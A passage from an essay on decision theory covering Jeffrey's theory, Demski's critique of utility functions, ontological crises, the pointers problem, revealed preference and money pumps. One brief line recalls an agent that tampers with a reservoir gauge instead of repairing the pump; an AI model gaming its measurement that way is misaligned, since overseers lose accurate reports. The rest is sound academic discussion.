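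The theory doesn't answer the emptiness objection. "I take 1B and get nothing" and "I take 2B and get nothing" are different propositions, and no axiom requires them to be equally desirable, so the theory allows Allais's choices. It also allows almost any other pattern. Suppose Maurice values Rome at 2, mountaineering at 1, and staying at home at 3 if he turned down Rome but 0 if he turned down the mountains. If he thinks these two ways of staying at home are equally likely, "I stay at home" is worth 1.5, and his ranking of the three holidays is transitive. But when we offer them in pairs, he chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, because he knows from each offer what he would be turning down by staying at home.

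### One ranking and two sets of beliefs

Savage's theorem yields a unique set of probabilities, while Bolker's does not. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, state exactly how much freedom remains. First we shift the desirabilities so that a proposition certain to be true scores 0, which for the walker means subtracting 6.5. We then pick a number *c* and replace each *P* with *P* × (*cV* + 1) and each *V* with *V* / (*cV* + 1). As long as *cV* + 1 is positive for every proposition, the new numbers represent the same preferences. With *c* = −0.2, the walker's become:

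| | Original probability | Original desirability | Altered probability | Altered desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Takes it, no rain | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.20 | −6.5 | 0.46 | −2.83 |
| Leaves it, no rain | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 11.67 |

The original numbers describe a woman who thinks rain is 40% likely whatever she does, and who hates getting wet. The altered numbers describe a woman who thinks rain is 64% likely overall, but 84% likely if she leaves her umbrella at home, because she superstitiously believes that leaving it brings on rain. She minds getting wet less than the first woman does, and would be delighted to stay dry with her hands free. Both women rank every proposition in the same order, so an observer who knows only their preferences can't tell which is which, or even whether a given woman thinks rain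 is more likely than not.

This may be one reason economists have mostly ignored the theory, since many of them think that preferences are our only evidence about beliefs. Joyce thinks the theory is right about this, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. His remedy is to add the person's judgements about which of two things is more likely, which would identify the superstitious walker. Another remedy is to assume that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Since *c* = −0.2 works only if nothing is worth 5 or more to the walker, *c* would have to be 0 if her desirabilities had no limits. Mongin and Baccelli find this assumption artificial.

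They were responding to Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), which uses an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory to argue that expected-utility theory demands more than rationality does. They accept his conclusion but not his argument for it. One step in the argument recovers Savage's rule inside Jeffrey's theory by multiplying the desirability of each combination of state and outcome by the state's unconditional probability and adding the results. With the original numbers, this gives 0.4 × (−6.5) + 0.6 × 3.5 = −0.5 for leaving the umbrella and 0.5 for taking it. With the altered numbers, leaving it scores about 2.4 and taking it 0.56. Savage's rule therefore ranks taking the umbrella higher with the original numbers and leaving it higher with the altered ones, although both sets represent the same preferences.

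Mongin and Baccelli also doubt that we can solve the problems with Savage's states, options and outcomes by refusing to distinguish them. They dislike the ban on propositions with zero probability, which the LessWrong post presents as an advantage. Players in a game, for example, often need to consider how they would respond to a move they are sure nobody will make. Bolker's theorem also requires that every proposition can be split into finer ones forever, whereas economists can choose between several versions of Savage's theorem, including some with finitely many states. Finite versions of Bolker's theorem exist, but they lack a uniqueness result.

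These objections are serious if Jeffrey's theory is supposed to be the foundation for all the others. They do less damage to the claim that people can value propositions, because that claim doesn't require that their beliefs can be recovered from their preferences alone.

### Demski's case against reductive utility

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used the theory to argue against a view of utility that he thought many of his colleagues took for granted. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), he calls this view reductive utility and gives it three tenets. First, the possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe. Second, the agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each of these worlds. Third, the function is computable, meaning that a computer program given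 a full description of a world could calculate its utility to any desired precision.

On this view, someone who cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can find them in a list of particle positions, so the function has to contain something like a beauty detector. To calculate expected utility, we first assign a utility to each world, then average over the worlds that the agent thinks possible.

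Demski proposes to start with the agent's viewpoint. The agent has beliefs and preferences about whatever she can think about, which he calls events (they play the role of Jeffrey's propositions). Events can be about tables and chairs as well as quarks. A complete world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it, and Bolker's axioms assume that no such event exists. The agent's valuations must satisfy Jeffrey's formula, but we don't derive them from the value of anything more basic. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

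Under the proposal, an agent doesn't have to evaluate an entire universe, which no real agent could do. But a utility function on worlds doesn't necessarily require this either. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes an agent whose utility depends on a vast number of things, most of which it never thinks about. To choose well, it only has to work out how its utility changes with the things its actions affect. The walker can do the same without first evaluating the history of the galaxy.

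### The button

Demski's argument against computability uses a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10.

No program can compute this utility function, even though it looks simple. Suppose a program could find the utility of any world to within 1. Given the world where nobody ever presses the button, it must print roughly −10 after reading some finite number of days, say a thousand. It will then print the same answer for a world that is identical for those thousand days but where the agent presses the button on day 1,001, even though the true utility of that world is 10.

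The agent can still have sensible expectations. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility after each day without a press is then easy to calculate:

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

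At no point does the agent have to examine an infinite future. (As Demski notes, an agent like this would press the button immediately.)

A reviewer of the LessWrong post questions whether this generalizes. In the reviewer's example, the agent instead believes that somebody picked a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and that the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. We can find out whether the button has been pressed by any particular day by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that it is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So the expected utility is uncomputable too, even though the agent's beliefs about each day are computable.

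Demski's fuller answer is to stop requiring exact expectations. He prefers a framework called logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations however it likes as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. Such an agent can reasonably estimate a number that it can't compute, but it can also make mistakes. If delay brings some benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it, and Demski accepts that this would be coherent. The reviewer was not convinced that logical induction solves the problem, and asked whether we need uncomputable utilities at all when nobody yet understands the computable case very well.

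The review shows that moving utility from worlds to events isn't enough to make expectations computable, because that also depends on the agent's beliefs. But Demski needs only one case where the expectations are computable and the utility function isn't, and the button is such a case. He later explained that computability was separate from the other two tenets, and that he had combined them into "a false dichotomy for illustration". Someone can reject complete physical worlds and still want computable utilities, or accept both such worlds and uncomputable utilities.

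### When physics drops a concept

Another disadvantage of defining utility on physical configurations is that theories of physics change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it can't plan towards the goal until it has resolved the problem. He argues that such agents need a definite procedure for redefining their goals in terms of the new model.

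Suppose two sisters, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to raise a glass at exactly the same moment. Then they learn from relativity that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, and that no observer's judgement is more correct than another's. Their wish referred to something that doesn't exist in modern physics. In practice this hardly matters, because observers travelling with the two planets would disagree by only a fraction of a second, so the sisters can keep a slightly vaguer version of their wish. But if they cared about exact simultaneity for its own sake, they can't work out from relativity what to want instead.

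Many such changes are harmless if utility attaches to events, as in Demski's account. People understood "my sister is well" before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and a person who learns about quantum fields doesn't have to revise how much she wants it to be true. If her utility function took particle positions as its input, she would have to rebuild it from scratch. The reviewer agrees that the problem is real, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete account would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that agents who follow it behave well.

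The reviewer also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does. Infra-Bayesian agents use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judge an option by its worst expected result. In the physicalist version, utility depends, roughly, on which computations the universe carries out, and this still makes sense after a change in physics. The reviewer admits that the theory has drawbacks, chiefly a monotonicity principle under which the agent can never prefer that a computation not happen, a strange restriction on anyone who wants to prevent suffering.

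Economists have studied a milder version of the same problem. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to people whose concepts of outcomes and states change over time. Outcomes that survive the change keep their relative utilities. When two outcomes merge, as when someone stops distinguishing "very rich" from "moderately rich", the strictest version of his theory makes the new utility a weighted average of the old ones. If "very rich" has utility 10, "moderately rich" has utility 6 and the second is three times as likely, "rich" has utility 7, as in Jeffrey's formula. Dietrich doubts that people do this, since someone who lacks the finer concepts could hardly average over them. His rule for surviving outcomes doesn't apply if none survive, which is the case that worried de Blanc.

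### Wanting ghosts to be happy

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) names the general difficulty and starts from two claims that are hard to deny. The first is that people care about the actual state of the world, including the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and not merely about their own estimate of it. The second is that the things they care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent variables in their models of the world, meaning that they infer these things from what they see and hear and never observe them directly. Some of these things may not exist outside the model. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and not just to seem happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

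The problem is to identify which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model. Wentworth thinks it can be solved in at least some cases. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree helps predict what the next will be like.

He raised the problem because it matters for AI systems meant to learn what people want. Suppose a system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She will give a low rank to worlds where she notices pictures of mass graves, and the system may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It could use her own model of the world instead, but then it would inherit her mistakes. A better model may not contain the things she cares about. Her choices also can't show how much she cares about strangers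 she will never meet, because nothing she does affects them.

Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, because values make sense only within a person's model. That seems too strong, and the ghost example doesn't support it. Someone who cares about ghosts can consider the proposition that there aren't any and give it a desirability. If she becomes certain of it, she has learned an ordinary fact. She stops ranking "the ghosts are happy" and keeps her other preferences. The sisters who wanted exact simultaneity are in a worse position. They had never considered that the question might have no answer, so they had no preference about that possibility, and neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's provides one.

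### Are propositions about the world?

Demski's approach doesn't require a return to the idea that people care only about what is in their heads, though it can look like one. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post favourably, took it to mean that his beliefs were about his experiences and thoughts rather than about the universe. But "My sister on Mars is well" is a proposition whose truth depends on her health. "I receive cheerful messages from my sister" is a different proposition, and a person can value either one without the other.

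Likewise, Jeffrey's theory can represent both of the agents in charge of the reservoir, the one that repairs the pump and the one that tampers with the gauge. A utility function on complete worlds can also represent both, so choosing between the two theories doesn't settle which agent we are dealing with.

Utility can attach to propositions without depending on how they are worded. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. On this view, "200 of the 600 survive" and "400 of the 600 die" are the same proposition, with the same desirability, because they are true in exactly the same worlds.

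Which propositions an agent can consider does depend on her. Nobody in 1800 wanted quantum computers or worried about the ozone layer, and some of what people want today may turn out to rest on concepts as confused as absolute simultaneity. An agent's concepts limit what she can have preferences about, and a confused concept sometimes leaves her with a preference that nothing could satisfy. Her remaining preferences are still about the world rather than her own concepts. For example, whether the sister on Mars is well doesn't depend on what physicists eventually conclude she is made of.

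## Is there a fact about what an agent prefers?

Explaining the Allais choices by regret assumes that the person choosing dislikes regret. If she doesn't, the table with two kinds of zero still fits her choices, but it describes her wrongly. Dreier's rule depends on the same sort of fact, since it counts two outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. So we need to know what makes it true that someone has a preference.

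Suppose Claire has picked 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. She will learn what she has won but not which ball came up, so she could expect to regret a loss on 1B but not a loss on 2B. Two theorists offer different explanations, each of which fits both choices. One thinks she chose 1A to avoid that regret. The other thinks she never thought about that regret and gives extra weight to the last percentage point before certainty, as in Buchak's theory.

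### Preferences as patterns of choice

On the economists' view, preferring 1A to 1B is just choosing 1A, or being disposed to choose it. This view is called revealed preference theory and goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in 2008. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) break that version down into several claims, one of which is that two theories are equivalent if they predict the same choices. If that claim is right, Claire's two theorists don't disagree until they find a choice on which their predictions differ.

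A further choice can distinguish Claire from Buchak's chooser. Suppose the organisers promise to show Claire the ball after the second draw. If she takes 2B and ball 11 comes up, she will know that 2A would have paid 100 million. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that only winning nothing can cause regret. To explain her choice of 1A, winning nothing with regret must have a utility more than 9 lower than winning nothing without it. If she expects to see the ball, the same penalty applies to ball 11 under 2B. This lowers the expected utility of 2B from 0.20 to less than 0.11, which is the expected utility of 2A, so she should switch to 2A. Buchak's chooser has no reason to switch, because seeing the ball changes neither the prizes nor their probabilities.

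A behaviourist can therefore take the question about regret seriously by treating it as a question about what else Claire would choose. A switch wouldn't quite settle the question, since she might only dread explaining the loss to her family. We could test that by showing her the ball in private.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading without denying that mental states explain what people do. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that Thoma likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. This explanation refers to attitudes to simple, recurring things. A decision-theoretic model needs much more specific outcomes, such as drinking decent tea, not from the last bag, on the day of a meeting, because otherwise her choices look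 inconsistent.

Thoma doubts that a sleepy person making coffee has formed any attitude to an outcome that specific. In her view, the preferences in the model summarize choices, and we explain those choices by the simpler desires we infer from their pattern. A preference for the whole outcome would explain very little. If a child says she swapped one picture card for another "because I preferred it", we still don't know what she liked about the card.

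The behavioural reading also lets economists apply the theory without knowing whether a choice came from habit, impulse or careful thought, and researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons. On this reading, the theory can still explain a choice by showing how the choice fits a wider pattern. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that revealed preference theorists should adopt this view of explanation, and so needn't accept the objection that they fail to identify causes.

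"Zero with regret" is one of Thoma's specific outcomes, while a dislike of regret is one of her simple attitudes. She can therefore accept that there is a fact about whether regret moved Claire, though it isn't a fact about the preferences in the model. In her earlier paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma also concedes that mental states have a limited role in describing an agent's options. The description has to fit what the agent believes about those options, or a change in her beliefs will look like an inconsistency in her choices. So even a behaviourist has to know something about Claire's mind before deciding how many different outcomes of zero to list in her table.

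Treating utilities as summaries of preferences is a problem when we want advice. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that on the orthodox view, having certain utilities and probabilities just means having preferences that match the resulting expected utilities. An agent then can't have those utilities and fail to follow them. If Claire asks whether she was right to take 1A, it won't help to show her that 1A has the highest expected utility according to utilities we inferred from her choice.

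### Preferences as causes of choice

Mentalists think a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls it a total comparative evaluation, meaning that Claire prefers 1A to 1B if she judges it better after considering everything she thinks relevant. Her choice is evidence of this judgement, but she could judge 1A better and still pick 1B by mistake.

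Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons. We can see only an electron's traces, such as the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of decision-making likewise contain something that plays the role of preferences. Anyone who accepts those theories should, by the usual standards of science, provisionally treat preferences as real.

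They also distinguish the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use from the claim that choices are the only things economic theories are about. Revealed preference theorists tend to conflate the two, but the second wouldn't follow even if the first were true. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about the people who cooked with them.

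The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because expected-utility theory predicts choices much less accurately than particle physics predicts what happens in a cloud chamber. It is also unclear which parts of the theory to treat as real. For example, the two translations of Buchak's formula into expected utilities gave the same prize very different values. Dietrich and List accept that a theory can give a simplified picture of mental states, as it might of a planet. But we can find out what the theory left out about the planet by inspecting it in other ways.

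For a mentalist, regret moved Claire if expecting it helped cause her choice. The evidence could include what she said while deciding and how she reacts to the offer to show her the ball. Dietrich and List make the same point about Sen's polite guest, who might care about manners or want her host's approval. Her choices alone may not reveal which, but her answer to a sincere question would differ between the two cases, and she might also behave differently when the host is out of the room.

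The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both views, arguing that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes. On this account, Claire and her brother could share a preference for 1A even if hers came from regret and his from a cautious way of weighing chances.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached the problem by asking how an outsider could work out what someone believes and wants. In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. For Lewis, the right account of Karl's mind is the one that best satisfies a set of principles. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly what we would expect of someone with his life history.

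In the same paper, Lewis described decision theory as our common-sense theory of persons, "elegantly systematized". Davidson also thought it refined everyday explanation, but he stressed its limits. Mongin explains in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun* (2011) that, for Davidson, different combinations of belief and desire account equally well for the same actions. A man carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. We can ask him, but then we have to interpret his answer too. Mongin is more optimistic, and argues that decision theory overcomes some of these limits with new concepts such as Savage's subjective probability, which relies on the model of a bet.

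An interpreter would look at much more than Claire's two choices. If she never checks lottery numbers she nearly played, and still complains about a house she didn't buy, a dislike of regret explains much of her behavior. It explains very little if she forgets a missed chance within hours.

Interpreting Claire charitably isn't enough to determine what she prefers, because some redescription will always make her look consistent. The interpreter also has to avoid attributing strange desires, such as Herb's desire about car shares.

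Economists may already interpret people in something like this way. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross argues that the best defence of mainstream microeconomic method appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

### When the question changes the answer

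All three views are harder to apply if people's preferences depend on how we ask about them. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment with pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

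In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. Later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Their choices and their prices in those pairs implied opposite preferences.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to eliminate it. One explanation they considered was that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists. In their 1979 paper, when subjects chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time if the questions were hypothetical and 70% of the time if real money was at stake.

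A reversal might mean that people's choices form a cycle, or that they misjudge prices. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested which by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sure sum. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. We then offer her a choice between each bet and $4.50. If she prefers the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she takes $4.50 over the long shot, she priced the long shot too high. Only about 10% of the reversals were cycles, and overpricing the long shot on its own explained about two-thirds. People naming a price seem to start from the $16 prize and not come down far enough.

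This suggests that many of these people had a fairly stable preference and were bad at turning it into a price. But they may instead have had no preference between the bets until somebody asked, and the two questions may have led them to create different ones. Thoma cites an overview by Lichtenstein and Slovic as evidence that people typically construct their preferences "on the fly", except when the outcomes are described very simply. If so, Claire may work out her answer to "did you expect to regret it?" on the spot rather than remember why she chose 1A.

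### Six versions of Claire

Suppose that instead of asking Claire, we knew what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we still couldn't infer what she wants from this alone. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn people's goals by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

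They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it.

The table below gives six ways of dividing Claire. I halved the prizes' utilities so that all rewards fall between −1 and 1, as Armstrong and Mindermann require. The first row also includes a penalty on 1B for a 1% chance of regret.

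| What she wants | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | How she picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money without regret | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.055 | 0.100 | Higher reward |
| Money | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.100 | A sure prize if there is one, otherwise higher reward |
| To do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Higher reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1A and 2B, whatever the rewards |
| Not to do what she does | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lower reward |
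| To avoid money | −0.500 | −0.545 | −0.055 | −0.100 | A sure prize if there is one, otherwise lower reward |

In every row, Claire chooses 1A and 2B. In the first row she is rational and dislikes regret, while in the second she wants only money and has a bias towards certainty. The third row uses the old method for describing any pattern of choice as maximizing utility. The last row reverses the second, so Claire wants to be poor but is very bad at pursuing that goal.

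The theorem generalizes this to any behaviour and any reward function. There is always a planner that turns the reward function into the behaviour, because we can use one like the planner in the fourth row, which ignores the rewards and does what Claire does. And any planner that can produce her behaviour will do so for some reward function.

Observing more choices doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that we know all of them. Suppose Claire switches to 2A when she expects to see the ball. We took this as a sign of regret by assuming that she picks what she values most. Someone who thinks she wants only money could reply that the prospect of seeing the ball flusters her into playing safe.

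### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most of these versions of Claire are absurd, but we can't rule them out by preferring simpler hypotheses, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and the absurd versions are among the simplest by this measure.

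Any correct division of Claire contains her behaviour, since we can recover it by running the planner on the reward function. Suppose the simplest correct division takes a program of 1,000 bits. A few more instructions will run the planner and record what Claire does. A few more will give a reward of 1 to everything she does and add the rule "take the higher reward". If all this takes 50 bits, the third row of the table needs at most 1,050 bits, however complicated Claire is. The fourth and fifth rows are just as easy to build. (The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Somebody could rig a language so that the true division of Claire was a single character.)

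The sensible divisions are probably much longer. To describe a person's biases properly, we would have to specify how strong each one is and, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We would also have to decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did about Allais's problem. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible divisions are more complex, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

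Their result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can get from the second row to the last just by putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and another inside the planner. So the two rows are about equally simple, although somebody trying to help Claire would give her money according to one and take it away according to the other.

### Adding assumptions, or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. This rules out the last row, but it leads the observer to mistake consistent errors for preferences. If Claire wants only money and her bias makes her take 1A a hundred times in a row, an observer who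 expects only random slips will conclude that she values 1A more. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and inferred people's preferences at the same time. That works better when the observer has guessed the right biases.

People often agree about what somebody wants and when she is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions beyond simplicity that we didn't learn from observation.

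A mentalist can rule out some of the absurd versions without knowing anything more about Claire. For Dietrich and List, part of what makes something a preference is that it motivates action. If Claire consistently steers away from high values of some function, that function doesn't describe what she prefers. This requirement excludes the last two rows, and also the fourth, where the rewards play no part in what she does. The first three rows remain, including both of our original explanations.

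Looking inside an agent could tell us more than its behaviour does. Two machines might behave identically even though one looks up its actions in a long list and the other calculates the value of each option. The theorem is about what we can infer from behaviour, so we could still tell the machines apart by opening them. With the agent that kept the reservoir full, we could read its CalculateUtility routine. Claire's brain has no part with that label, so we would still need an assumption about which activity in it counts as wanting something.

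Lewis allowed himself all the physical facts about Karl, including the ones inside Karl's head, and still needed principles to get from them to Karl's desires. If somebody proved that two quite different accounts of Karl satisfied all our principles perfectly, Lewis thought this would only show that we hadn't found all the principles yet. This view fits the last row well, since hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that Claire wants to be poor. It is less convincing about the first two rows, which reasonable people could argue about for years.

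### Unknown facts and missing ones

Dietrich and List distinguish a question that our evidence can't settle from a question that has no answer. For example, most economists think there is no fact about which zero and unit are right for a traveller's utilities, so more evidence couldn't reveal one. Davidson took a similar view of the choice between equally good interpretations, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

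Whether regret or a bias towards certainty explains Claire's choice is a different kind of question. If she pictured herself losing on 1B and recoiled, that is a fact about her, even if she has since forgotten it and nobody can ever find out. The explanation may also matter to somebody choosing on her behalf, who should take 1A if she dislikes regret, but 1B if she wants only money and is misled by certainty.

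Preference reversals may include cases where the person has a preference and cases where she has none. If she has always liked safe bets but names an ill-considered price, she has a preference that the price doesn't reflect. If she had never thought about such bets, she may have had no preference before she was asked to choose between them or price them.

It is harder to say whether Claire's caution is something she wants or only the way she chooses. Buchak's formula and the flat penalty for risk ranked Allais's four gambles in the same order, so we can't settle this from her choices among them. Suppose, though, that she had taken 1B and won 100 million. We could ask whether she would rather have had the same money without the risk. If the risk itself bothers her, she should say yes, and the risk belongs in the description of what happened to her. If she is cautious only in the way Buchak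 describes, she would be indifferent now that she has the money. She may also find that she has no view, in which case there may be no fact that makes either description right.

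## Do money-pump arguments and utility-based models of agents survive?

Claire's choices of 1A and 2B fit at least two accounts of what she wants. Some decision theorists think we can criticize her without deciding which account is right, because a trader could use a money pump against her either way. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free.

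### Two cents

*The Allais Paradox* describes such a trade for Yudkowsky's dollar version of the problem, in which 1A is a certain $24,000 and 1B is a 33/34 chance of $27,000. At noon the trader rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and Claire gets nothing. Otherwise, he checks a switch at 12:05. If the switch is set to A, he pays her $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $27,000 unless the die shows 34.

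The switch starts at A, and Claire is willing to pay a penny to act on either of her preferences. Before noon, A gives her a 34% chance of $24,000 and B gives her a 33% chance of $27,000. These are 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. Say the die shows 12. Now A gives her $24,000 for certain and B gives her a 33/34 chance of $27,000. These are 1A and 1B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

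| Hundred-sided die | Claire leaves the switch alone | Claire pays to move it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–34 | $24,000 | $23,999.98 |
| 35–100 | $0 | −$0.01 |

She does worse whatever the die shows, and her average loss is 0.34 × 2 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.34 cents.

Her preference reverses at noon even though the prizes haven't changed. In a comment on his follow-up post, Yudkowsky traced this to how people measure the distance between probabilities. Under expected utility, the step from 33% to 34% must count as much as the step from 99% to 100%. If steps near certainty count for more, learning about the die roll can change how far apart two options seem, and so which one a person prefers.

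The money-pump argument requires only that Claire paid for something she could have had for nothing. It doesn't depend on the trader making a profit. The trader collects two cents and then hands over $24,000, and one of Yudkowsky's readers would happily pay both pennies, take the money and refuse to play again.

### Paying the trader to go away

Claire can also avoid the money pump. Another reader pointed out that she knows before noon that she will pay to move the switch back, so she may as well leave it alone and keep her money. Gustafsson accepts this kind of defence in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

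He therefore arranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. Suppose the switch starts at B. If the game survives the noon roll, the trader will offer to move the switch to A for free. Claire knows she would accept, so before noon she effectively holds 2A. But before making that offer, the trader offers to go away and leave the switch at B if she pays him a penny. If she pays, she gets 2B less a penny, and if she refuses, she gets 2A. She pays as long as she prefers 2B by more than a penny, even though she could have had 2B for free by turning down both offers.

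Allais's original problem with the urn needs a more elaborate trade, because the two options in each choice share a prize on balls 12 to 100. Gustafsson's solution is to toss a coin between the two choices. Suppose Claire starts with a package that gives her 1B if the coin lands tails and 2A if it lands heads. After the toss, the trader will offer to swap 1B for 1A, or 2A for 2B, at a price of two francs. She would accept either swap. Before the toss, however, the package has these chances:

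| | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without swaps: 1B or 2A | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| With swaps: 1A or 2B | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The swaps will cost her two francs and leave her overall chances unchanged. So if the trader offers beforehand to go away for one franc, she should pay him. She then has her original package and one franc less.

### What did the penny buy?

One of Yudkowsky's readers was unconvinced by the original trade, saying they would gladly pay both cents and not regret it afterwards, just as they don't regret buying insurance in a year when they stay healthy.

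The comparison doesn't quite work for the second penny. Claire used it to buy certainty that she would have had for free if she had never touched the switch. All she got for her two cents was a chance of $27,000 until noon. She might value that, since people buy lottery tickets partly for the pleasure of imagining a win. If the pleasure was worth more than 1.34 cents to her, she got a bargain.

She has a better answer to Gustafsson's version if she made Allais's choices to avoid regret. Suppose she pays the trader a penny to go away, the game continues after the noon roll, and the 34-sided die then shows 34. She gets nothing, but nobody offered her a certain $24,000 after noon. If she had kept her penny and then refused to move the switch to A, the same roll would have left her with nothing after turning down a certain $24,000. Paying the penny protected her from the regret she wanted to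 avoid.

To call the penny a loss, the critic has to assume that two courses of action that pay the same sums are equally good for the agent, apart from the penny. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, shows how odd this assumption can be with the example of an airline that claims to have money-pumped anyone who buys a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home. The traveller is back where she started with less money, but she wanted to spend time in Paris.

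Gustafsson's final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so the traveller's outcome includes the visit. If Claire cares about regret, the theorist should likewise include it in her outcomes. Her choices may then satisfy the axioms, and if they do, the trader has nothing to exploit. A money pump therefore works only against someone who still violates the axioms after the theorist has listed everything she cares about.

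Without some limit on that list, money-pump arguments would work against no one, since anyone could say that she cares about how she got each thing. Like Broome, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one is being pumped. By the last trade, the chance to keep the original item for free is gone, and that loss should matter no more than any other sunk cost. He thinks it is also irrational to care about sticking to a plan merely because one made it. He acknowledges that these are substantive limits on what people may want and that a purely formal decision theory would not impose them.

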